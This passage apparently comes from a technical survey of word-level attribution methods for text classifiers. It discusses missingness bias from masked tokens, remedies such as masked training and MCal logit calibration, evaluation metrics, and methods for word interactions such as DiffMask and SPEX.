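Input reduction alone does not prove that the model is responding to the removal, because a fragment that puzzles people may still contain a cue that the model learned from real data. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example that is harder to explain by such a cue. A sentiment classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the unknown token lowered the probability to 71.7%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it by 23 points, to 94.8%, although neither word carries sentiment and the text was then nearly all unknown tokens.

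The term "missingness bias" comes from research on images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete grid of pixels, so they blacked out small square patches. The second classifier, a vision transformer, splits a picture into patches and treats them as tokens, so they could leave the patches out.

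With half of each image blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions moved towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture covered in black squares does look a little like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the masking pattern. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches went first. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when they changed, they tended to change to something related. (Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls as predictions concentrate on a few of them. When clean predictions are spread evenly, the divergence above equals the maximum possible entropy minus the observed entropy.)

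The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different colours in place of removed patches, and the patches LIME picked out agreed between colours barely more than random choices would. They then removed the top-scoring patches using four sets of scores: the model's own, those of a copy trained from another random start, those of the other type of network, and random ones. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four sets, while the transformer's changed fastest with its own scores.

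When Jain and colleagues removed image patches, their transformer kept the position codes of the remaining ones. They thought text was the easy case because one can simply remove words from a sentence, but deleting a word shifts the words after it. Blocking attention to the word is the closer equivalent for text.

Hase and colleagues tested whether this matters for text. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film reviews. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens at random, removed them in five ways, and compared accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from what replaced them.

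Blocked attention and the mask token gave the highest accuracy. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over sampled replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. A fluent replacement can lower accuracy by reversing the meaning of a review, so this last result doesn't necessarily mean that sampled text is unfamiliar to the classifier.

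### Training on masked text

One possible remedy is to add masked texts to the training data. Hase and colleagues do this in a method they call Counterfactual Training, which adds a masked copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. One gap of 2.2 points remained, between blocked attention and zero vectors when 80% of the tokens were missing.

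Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned their models to maximise entropy on reduced examples, which pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all labels. Hase and colleagues instead use the original label as the target, which pushes the output towards whatever the remaining words predict. When every word except "horrible" is masked, Feng and colleagues' target is 50–50 and Hase and colleagues' is "negative". The original label is better for estimating word effects, because "horrible" should affect the prediction even when it is the only word left.

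*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests models on text with every word masked. Such text contains no evidence, so the best strategy is to predict the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below that baseline. Masked fine-tuning, which trains on both masked and unmasked texts, fixed this without lowering performance on intact texts. It required roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two sets of question-answering tasks. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can handle fully masked text correctly and still respond oddly to half-masked text, for which the correct accuracy is unknown.

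A language model can also learn from masked text from the start of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by restoring missing tokens and writes by filling in a row of mask tokens. For each block of training text, a program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability, so the model trains on blocks ranging from nearly intact to almost entirely masked. Madsen and colleagues describe the resulting mask embedding as a learned representation of "no information at this position". When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the user's prompt as well as the response, whereas LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, was trained at that stage with masks only in the response.

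This means Steerling-8B was trained on inputs like a prompt with a masked token, but two doubts remain about its word scores. Madsen and colleagues compute the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask embedding as the reference. They write that the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask embedding to the word's embedding. Strictly, it was trained only on the two ends, because a training text contains either the mask or the word, never a blend. The paper's four interpretability metrics also don't test the word scores, because they concern the model's internal concepts.

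The mask token also stands for both "no information" and a hidden word that the model is trained to infer from context. If the context makes "hot" almost certain before "air balloon", masking "hot" may change the prediction little, for the same reason that predictable words scored near zero with sampled replacements.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2018 for a different purpose, to compare methods of scoring features. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest and measures how far accuracy falls. Pham and colleagues followed this procedure in their retraining tests on film reviews.

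When accuracy falls on masked inputs, one can't tell whether the model lacks information or is reacting to unfamiliar inputs. Training on masked data removes the second explanation. Hase and colleagues object that for a single finished model there is nothing to separate, because replacing the words did change its prediction, and that a model trained on masked texts would be a different model. They therefore base their own case on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what a model learned from data, not the accidents of its random starting point.

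ROAR cannot evaluate the explanation of a single prediction, because it needs scores for a whole dataset and the model must be retrained for each share of words removed. The retrained model may also learn from the pattern of the masks. If a scoring method tends to mark more words in negative reviews than in positive ones, the model can infer the label from the number of masks, so its accuracy stays high even though the important words are gone.

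Jain and colleagues tried to remedy the bias by retraining the models on images with patches removed at random. After they retrained the ResNet with half of the patches missing, its own LIME scores clearly beat random scores and those from other models. Retraining hardly changed the results for the transformer, which had shown little bias beforehand.

### Correcting the logits

Retraining is expensive, and impossible for anyone who can only query a model. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the network as it is and corrects its logits:

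R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of logits, W is a square matrix and b is a list of constants. With m labels, there are m² + m numbers to learn, which is 20 for a question with four possible answers. MCal chooses them to minimise

loss(W, b) = average of CrossEntropy(R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)))

where f(x′) stands for the logits for a masked text and Class(f(x)) for the label that the same network gives the intact text. Cross-entropy is minus the log of the probability assigned to that label. No true labels are necessary.

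Suppose a classifier with two labels gives a masked review logits of 0.2 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative", so the probability of "positive" is 0.38. If MCal has learned from many examples that masking makes the positive logit 1.5 too low, it leaves W as the identity matrix and sets b to (1.5, 0). The corrected logits are 1.7 and 0.7, which raises the probability of "positive" to 0.73.

The loss is convex in W and b, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the corrected logits are a linear function of W and b plus a constant. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. But convexity does not guarantee that a minimum exists, so it does not support Sridhar and colleagues' conclusion that training always converges to an optimal solution. On texts with no masking, the uncorrected logits already give the target label every time, so scaling W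 up always reduces the loss further. In practice, training stops after 5,000 steps.

Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias varies with the share of words masked, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate, such as 10% or 20%, and using the one whose rate is closest to that of the text being classified.

For language, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. It replaces between 0% and 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". The table shows the missingness bias averaged over these rates, as reported in the paper's submitted draft.

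| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Temperature scaling (divides all logits by one number) | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| Platt scaling (one factor and one constant per label) | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

If a model normally chose each of four answers equally often, a bias of 0.161 would correspond to one answer rising from 25% to just over half. MCal removed nearly all of the bias on both datasets. The value of 0.781 for temperature scaling looks like a misprint. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive number, so the largest logit stays the largest, and the predicted labels and the bias should not change.

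Fine-tuning on masked text helped surprisingly little here, given Hase and colleagues' results. The comparison was not quite even, because MCal had a separate correction for each masking rate while the fine-tuned model had to handle all rates. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that this explains MCal's lead. With a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

MCal's training also aims at something close to a low bias score, and a low score doesn't establish that word scores have improved. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP picked out better image regions after the correction, according to a metric that relies on masking. For text, there is only an illustration with GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In one, "hematuria" (blood in the urine) became more important after the correction, which makes medical sense, but Sridhar and colleagues say experts would still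 have to check such changes.

The algebra limits what MCal can do for word effects measured in logits. When two texts get the same correction, b cancels out of the difference between them:

R(z₁) − R(z₂) = W(z₁ − z₂)

Suppose again that each mask lowers the log-odds by 0.5. A 200-word review with one masked word has a masking rate of 0.5%, so it gets the same correction as the intact review, and each word's measured effect still includes the spurious 0.5, rescaled by W. The correction does change effects on probability. If masking "masterpiece" in the invented review lowers the log-odds from −0.5 to −2.0, the word's effect on the probability is 0.26 before the correction and 0.35 after it. LIME can benefit more because its texts range from lightly to heavily masked, and separate corrections for different masking rates can remove the part of the output that depends only on the number of masks.

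MCal needs the logits for pairs of clean and masked texts, which some commercial interfaces do not return. With many labels, W has so many entries that it can overfit, in which case Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large values or adjusting each logit separately. They also caution that a linear correction may not be enough for every kind of model. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the altered inputs that explanation methods create. Even when a masked text keeps the right label, it can therefore distort a word effect measured in probability.

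### Is it still the same model?

One objection to all these remedies is that a retrained or corrected model is no longer the one somebody wanted to explain. Hase and colleagues make this argument against methods that train a second model only to evaluate explanations. They propose training on masked text from the outset and deploying that model. The explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions, though its accuracy is 0.7 points lower. This answers the objection for developers but not for an auditor examining a classifier already in use.

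An auditor can measure very different effects for the two models even if they agree on every ordinary text. Suppose "stunning" and "cinematography" both occur in every positive review and in no negative one. The original classifier responds only to "stunning", so masking that word lowers its output from 1 to 0. Now someone retrains it on masked copies, some of which hide "stunning" but keep "cinematography" and the label "positive". The loss is lowest if the new classifier outputs 1 for these texts, so it learns to use "cinematography" as a substitute. Masking "stunning" then no longer has any effect, although both classifiers give the same predictions on all intact reviews.

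Training on masked text makes the mask token familiar, but it also rewards a model for inferring the missing text from what remains, which is the context-dependent replacement that Janzing and colleagues argued against. If a word has zero effect in a model trained this way, that result is correct for that model but may be wrong for the earlier model that was not trained on masked text.

MCal does not change the classifier's weights, so it cannot create new substitutes inside the network. But it is trained to predict the label of the full text, so the corrected probability estimates how the classifier would label the full text, given its response to a fragment. On intact texts, the correction for a masking rate of zero should preserve the labels, but it can inflate the probabilities because scaling up W keeps lowering the loss.

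Whether to correct for the mask token depends on the question. No correction is needed to find out what the unmodified classifier outputs for that exact masked input. But measuring what it learned about "masterpiece" requires separating the effect of the word from that of the token that replaced it, and every method of doing so adds an assumption. An auditor can report the corrected and uncorrected effects together, and neither is safe to quote alone if they have opposite signs.

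### Judging masking scores by more masking

Researchers often evaluate word scores by masking the words that the scores rank highest. Two common metrics are

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the top words)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(top words alone)

where f is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full text. Good scores should produce high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The metric differs from the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding a word would produce a prediction.)

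Testing scores by masking words is circular if the scores themselves come from masking. When only one word is removed, comprehensiveness is that word's effect, so ranking words by their effects always gives the highest possible value, even on a network with random weights. If the mask token distorts the output, it distorts the score and the metric in the same way, and the two still agree. When more words are removed, the link is looser but still strong. Pham and colleagues, for example, found that scores did best on tests that removed words the same way the scoring method did.

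Hase and colleagues tested a random search that tries up to about 1,000 random sets of words for each text and keeps the set with the best value on the metric. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The search uses no information about how the classifier works other than the metric's value for each set.

On SNLI, the sets of words found by random search had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, so the classifier was more confident with a few words than with the full text. Average sufficiency was 15.4 points for classifiers trained on masked text. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on masked text lowered comprehensiveness from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it never trained on. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in how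 the models work, though, since models trained on masked text can learn to rely on more words.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Crothers and colleagues examined BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They ranked the words with integrated gradients, replaced them one by one with the unknown token until the predicted label changed, and recorded the share of words they had to replace. Fidelity is 100% minus the average share, and a text whose label never changes counts as zero. The table also shows macro F1, which measures how well the models classify ordinary texts.

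| Dataset | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

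On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify about equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. The last column suggests that this gap comes from how the models respond to masked text, rather than from RoBERTa being less interpretable, as an earlier study had inferred from a similar gap. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic. Yet BERT changed its label at some point for 91% of the comments, so it must have labelled most of the harmless ones toxic once they contained enough unknown tokens. RoBERTa mostly kept the correct label, which gave it a low fidelity score.

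Counting only the comments whose label changed reverses the ranking. RoBERTa's 11.8 comes entirely from the 14% of comments whose label changed, so their average fidelity is about 84, compared with about 33 for BERT. RoBERTa's label changed after only about 16% of the words in those comments were masked, and BERT's after about 67%.

Crothers and colleagues also found that, as masking increased, the networks' average internal vector for the texts moved away from that for the originals. In the short film reviews, masking just two important words moved many texts outside the region of ordinary texts on a two-dimensional map. They infer that this movement makes the models' behaviour unpredictable, which is plausible, but they did not test whether it causes the changes of label.

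Fidelity also depended heavily on how a model was trained. On Civil Comments, further training on adversarial examples (texts altered to fool a classifier) raised BERT's fidelity on ordinary texts from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which of four programs had produced the examples. Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still accept fidelity metrics for comparing explanations of the same model, but this is safe only if the explanations do not themselves come from masking. They point out that some alternatives, such as altering words one at a time and correlating the changes with the scores, also amount to checking one explanation against another.

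Two kinds of test avoid this circularity, at least partly. The first, used by Jain and colleagues, compares importance scores with random scores and with scores from other models. This can expose a metric that mainly measures the reaction to masking, because all the scores then do about equally well. The second uses a classifier whose important words are known in advance, like the simple rules on which Mardaoui and Garreau tested LIME.

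## Phrases, interacting words and redundant words

Masking one word at a time can give a very wrong estimate of a phrase's effect. In the invented "not good" example, the separate effects of the two words add up to almost three times the effect of the phrase. In other texts, each word can have an effect of zero even though the words together determine the prediction.

### Joint effects and interactions

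The joint effect of several words is the change in output when a researcher removes them together. For "not good", it is 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35. Removing only "good" gives an effect of −0.25 and removing only "not" gives −0.75, so the individual effects add up to −1.0.

The formula behind the example accounts for the difference. With g and n equal to 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a masked one, the output is

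f(g, n) = 0.50 + 0.40g − 0.10n − 0.65gn

The coefficient of the last term, −0.65, is the interaction. This term contributes only when both words are present, so masking either word removes it. The sum of the single effects therefore includes it twice, as (0.40 − 0.65) + (−0.10 − 0.65) = −1.0, while the joint effect includes it once, as 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.65 = −0.35.

A researcher can also compute the interaction directly from the four outputs:

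interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither) = 0.15 − 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.50 = −0.65

The interaction is the joint effect minus the effects each word has without the other (+0.40 and −0.10). Subtracting the effects each word has in the full phrase would instead give +0.65, so the sign of a reported interaction depends on which single-word effects the researcher subtracted.

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "moving", and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 if neither is. Masking only one word leaves the output at 0.9, so each word has a single effect of 0, but their joint effect is 0.4. Someone who masked one word at a time would conclude that neither matters. With three such words, masking any two of them would also leave the output unchanged.

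Random token dropout does detect these words. If it masks each word half the time, the average effect of "superb" is 0.2, because the word adds 0.4 when "moving" is missing and nothing otherwise. But two words that each added 0.2 in every context would have the same averages, so the averages alone don't show that the words are redundant.

The interaction between "superb" and "moving" is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. It is negative because "moving" duplicates "superb", whereas the interaction in "not good" is negative because "not" reverses "good". Telling redundancy from reversal requires looking at the four outputs.

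### Necessity and sufficiency

Two quantities from Judea Pearl's work on causation separate the questions that a single effect runs together. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing a word would undo a prediction. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce it. With Y(1) and Y(0) for the label with and without the word, and y for the prediction in question, they are

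necessity = P(Y(0) ≠ y | word present, Y = y)

sufficiency = P(Y(1) = y | word absent, Y ≠ y)

Both concern labels, so the examples assume that the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of "positive" is above 0.5, "negative" when it is below 0.5 and "undecided" when it is exactly 0.5. In the table, the four possible maskings of each pair of words are equally likely.

| Word | Prediction | Necessity in the full text | Necessity over all maskings | Sufficiency over all maskings |
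|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" (or "moving") | Positive | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not" | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "good" after "not" | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Superb" appears in two maskings labeled positive, and removing it changes the label only in the one where "moving" is already masked. Adding "superb" to the text with neither word always makes the label positive. "Superb" is therefore sufficient for the label but not necessary, which its single effect of zero does not show. The two words together are necessary, since removing both leaves the classifier undecided.

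These probabilities don't measure the size of a change. "Good" scores zero in the last row, although it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.15. Sufficiency is also undefined when the situation its definition starts from never occurs, as in the loan decision example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

### Why effects shrink among similar words

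Real texts contain many partly redundant words. In the workshop paper *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences of this redundancy in Amazon reviews of Kindle books. Their outcome is the review's true label, so they estimate world effects. They grouped sentences by how far words with the same sentiment as the word under study outnumbered words with the opposite sentiment, not counting the word itself.

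| Surplus of words with the same sentiment | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A cut-off that keeps only words with large effects could discard "excellent" because reviewers often use it alongside "marvelous". Cheng, Li and colleagues propose ranking words by necessity and sufficiency instead.

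Each sentence has only one observed label, so they need an assumption to estimate these probabilities. They assume monotonicity, meaning that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different contexts. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label for a sentence with a positive word, and p₀ the probability for a comparable sentence without it. Under monotonicity, a share p₀ of sentences would be positive either way, a share 1 − p₁ would be negative either way, and the word switches the remaining p₁ − p₀. This gives

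necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Both fractions have the effect as their numerator. If p₁ is 0.95 and p₀ is 0.40, the effect is 0.55, necessity is 0.58 and sufficiency is 0.92. If other praise raises p₀ to 0.85, the effect falls to 0.10 and necessity falls in proportion, to 0.11. Sufficiency falls only to 0.67, because its denominator, 1 − p₀, shrinks too.

To estimate p₁ and p₀, Cheng, Li and colleagues compress BERT's representation of each sentence to between 3 and 50 numbers. They fit one logistic regression to the sentences that contain the word and another to those that don't. The sign of the word's estimated effect determines whether they use the formulas for positive or negative words. They average necessity over the sentences whose label matches the word's sentiment, and sufficiency over the rest. Finally, they blank out the words with the lowest values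 and retrain the classifier.

The evidence for ranking words by necessity and sufficiency is mixed. On IMDB sentences, people had marked 39.3% of the words this ranking removed as spurious, compared with 34.8% for a ranking by average effects. On Wikipedia comments, the shares were 28.9% and 42.1% respectively. A second model trained on the human marks did better with necessity and sufficiency scores than with average effects on all four datasets.

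They acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" may violate monotonicity. If the invented figures for "not good" were probabilities of true labels, the necessity of "good" after "not" would be (0.15 − 0.40)/0.15 = −1.67, which is impossible for a probability.

### Identity words in hate speech classifiers

To measure a word's effect on a classifier, one can run the classifier on altered texts instead of assuming monotonicity. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers that detect hate speech. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for a hate speech label, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not sufficient, since merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

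To estimate necessity, they mask random sets of words that include "women", fill the gaps and measure how often the hateful label disappears. To estimate sufficiency, they keep "women", replace random sets of the other words and measure how often the label remains, relative to a baseline. A version of GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven tokens. They trained it on harmless texts because a model trained on all comments might generate new abuse around "women", and the effect of that abuse would then be attributed to the word.

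Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets labelled for either hate or general abuse. They computed scores on hateful test sentences about women and Muslims, then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups. The table shows four of the results, with each dataset named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

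| Training data and labels | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP score | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

SHAP gives "Muslims" nearly the same score for the two classifiers in the last two rows, but one flags harmless mentions more than three times as often as the other. Their sufficiency scores reflect this difference. Across all six classifiers and both groups, high sufficiency mostly went with high error rates, though this is a small sample.

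Necessity predicted errors less reliably. Balkır and colleagues expected classifiers with low necessity for identity words to flag abuse of people outside protected groups as hateful. The classifier with the highest necessity made almost no such errors, but three classifiers with a necessity of 0.82 for "women" flagged 15%, 28% and 61% of the abuse aimed at individuals. One reason may be that the method often masks other words along with "women", so masking "hate" can be what removes the hateful label. Balkır and colleagues reduce this problem by giving a text with k masked words a weight proportional to 1/k.

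### Averaging over the words around a phrase

Masking a whole phrase gives its joint effect, but this still depends on the words around it. Jin, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, average over those words in a method called sampling and occlusion:

1. Choose a phrase and mask the ten words next to it.
2. Let a language model propose replacements for those neighbours, given the phrase and the rest of the sentence.
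3. Run the classifier on the new sentence twice, with the phrase present and with padding tokens in its place, and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat this for 20 sets of neighbours and average the differences.

A phrase therefore takes 40 runs. The interaction between two adjacent phrases is the score of the combination minus the two separate scores.

To score "good" in "not good", the method replaces "not" with sampled words. Suppose 10% of the samples are "not" again and the others have no effect on the output. "Good" scores +0.335, the same as its corpus average, whereas masking it gave −0.25. If the language model proposes "good" after "not" half the time and a neutral word otherwise, "not" scores −0.425. The whole phrase has no neighbours left to replace and scores −0.35. The estimated interaction is −0.35 − (0.335 − 0.425) = −0.26, which is smaller in magnitude than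 the true −0.65 because the sampling sometimes puts the other word back.

Jin and colleagues also describe a version that keeps chosen context words fixed. If "not" stays fixed in "not very interesting", "interesting" gets a negative score, as it does when one simply masks it. Fixing context words shows a word's role in this particular sentence, while sampling them comes closer to showing its usual role.

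On film reviews, Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear classifier, and phrase scores with sentiment ratings from human readers. For BERT, the correlation for words rose from 0.22 with ordinary masking to 0.63 with their method, and for phrases from 0.41 to 0.66. Neither comparison directly measures what BERT does. A linear classifier gives each word one coefficient for all contexts, so averaging over contexts would bring the word scores closer to those coefficients whether or not it described BERT more accurately.

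In a more convincing test, Jin and colleagues trained a network on normal sentences but gave it reversed labels for single words, so its behaviour on isolated words was known. When they scored words by feeding them to the network one at a time, the scores had a correlation of −0.38 with the linear coefficients. Sampling and occlusion still achieved a correlation above 0.60 because it scores each word inside a sentence.

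### Testing every phrase

Exclusion-Inclusion, a method from Maji, Bali and colleagues (2020), in *Exclusion and Inclusion*, keeps the original context and tests every run of consecutive words. For each phrase, the program replaces the words with zeros, as in padding, runs the model again and computes

EI score = 100 × (output with the phrase − output without it) / output with the phrase

A sentence of n words has n(n + 1)/2 contiguous phrases, including single words, or 210 for a 20-word sentence. Testing longer phrases can reveal redundant words. In "superb, moving", each word scores 0% on its own, but the phrase scores 44%. The percentages can mislead when the classifier's output is small, as in "not good", where the scores for the positive label are −167% for "good", −500% for "not" and −233% for the phrase.

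When the model predicts a number, such as an essay's grade, the program first tests which phrases reduce the error. It then replaces all the unimportant phrases with zeros and computes EI scores for the rest. Maji and colleagues write that this replacement never increases the error. That can't hold in general, because two redundant phrases can each look unimportant even when removing both increases the error.

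They also propose a shortcut for long texts. The program removes one word and, if the output falls, removes the next word too. It stops when a further removal no longer lowers the output. If the search for phrases that raise the output starts from "superb", it stops immediately, because removing that word alone changes nothing. The shortcut therefore misses phrases whose effect appears only when several words are removed together, which are the ones that make testing several words worthwhile.

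Maji and colleagues support the method with a few film reviews and an essay, but don't measure how accurate its scores are. One reviewer begins by writing that there is "no art here" but still calls the film a good yarn. The review is labeled positive, but the model predicted negative, and according to the scores, the opening words caused the error. The method can't single out two interacting words at opposite ends of a text, because any phrase that contains both also contains everything between them.

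### The smallest set that changes the decision

Another approach is to search for the fewest words, anywhere in the text, whose removal changes the label. Li and colleagues state the problem as

minimise |D| subject to label(text without D) ≠ label(text)

where D is the set of removed words and |D| is its size. In the examples above, the answer is "not" alone for "not good", and both words for "superb" and "moving". Trying every set is impossible for a review of 120 words, which has 2¹²⁰ of them.

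Li and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A second network goes through the text and decides whether to keep or remove each word. The classifier itself stays fixed. If the label changes, the reward is 1/|D|, so removing one word earns 1 and removing ten earns 0.1. If the label stays the same, the reward is zero. They then subtract a penalty:

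penalty = γ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

zₜ is 1 if the network removes word t and 0 if it keeps it. The sum counts the pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence where one is removed and the other kept, and γ sets the size of the penalty. With γ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for removing three adjacent words from the middle of a sentence and 0.6 for removing three scattered words. The penalty favours removing whole phrases, even if a scattered set of the same size would also change the label.

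Li and colleagues tried this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate value, rooms, service and location from 1 to 5. Guests who like a hotel tend to rate everything highly, so for each aspect they picked the 50,000 reviews whose rating differed most from the other ratings. They searched for deciding words in two models: a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and a memory network, which applies attention to words and sentences.

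The search generally found phrases about the right aspect, but for the LSTM it had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects or the hotel as a whole. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better and more interpretable model. They base this on sample reviews and don't report how many words had to be removed for each model. Because the search uses each model's internal representations, a poor result may also mean that it missed a smaller set of words that would have changed the label. The search is rewarded for any change of label, so changing a rating from 4 to 5 counts as much as changing it from 5 to 1.

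### Words the model can do without

The opposite search removes as many words as possible without changing the prediction. De Cao and colleagues object that this search suffers from hindsight bias, because the model may have used a word when processing the full text even if the prediction stays the same without it.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 8, 3, 1, 3, 9, a search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "yes" keeps only a single 8. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must count both 8s and 1s.

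Their alternative, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict from the network's internal vectors which tokens are dispensable. There is one for the embeddings and one for each layer. If the classifier at any layer up to the chosen one votes to drop a token, DiffMask replaces it with a learned baseline vector and runs the network again. Training solves

minimise the number of tokens kept, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ m

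where D measures how far the new output ŷ is from the original output y, and m is the permitted difference. The classifiers learn from many texts, so they can't search for a lucky subset of each one. When De Cao and colleagues optimised the masks separately for each text, the results resembled those of the ordinary search.

In the counting task, DiffMask keeps every digit at the embedding layer, where the embeddings contain no information about which digits to count. After the next layer has combined the digits with the question, DiffMask keeps only the 8s and 1s.

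The same contrast appears when a 24-layer BERT model is asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage also names the hotels where both teams stayed. The ordinary search keeps only the answer, "Stanford University", and discards even the question. DiffMask keeps the question, the word "practice" and the names of possible answers, and drops "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers.

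De Cao and colleagues also tested their mask optimisation method against an exact search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words. When optimised separately for each sentence, the method found a smallest possible set for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, the type of reinforcement learning that Li and colleagues used. Approximate searches can therefore often miss the smallest set, even in short texts.

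The removal experiment correctly shows that removing "superb" leaves the prediction unchanged when "moving" is present. Hindsight bias is the mistake of inferring from this that the classifier ignores "superb". DiffMask has a similar limit. Its classifiers can show that a layer contains enough information to identify a dispensable token, but not that the network uses that information. The baseline vector is also trained to preserve the output, so it may not be a neutral stand-in for a missing word.

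### Interactions in long texts

A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, far too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the important ones by assuming that they are few and that each involves only a few words.

SPEX represents the output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set of words T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Here S is the set of words present, and the sign depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the words in T. For "not good", the coefficients are 0.4875 for the empty set, −0.0375 for "good", 0.2125 for "not" and −0.1625 for the pair. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives the average effects, +0.075 for "good" and −0.425 for "not". Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction, −0.65.

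SPEX chooses groups of masks so that combining the outputs within a group gives a sum of many coefficients. Most coefficients are close to zero, so the sum often contains only one large coefficient. SPEX then reverses the masking of selected words throughout the group, which flips the sign of the large coefficient if the coefficient's set contains an odd number of the selected words. The pattern of flips identifies the words in the set. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels.

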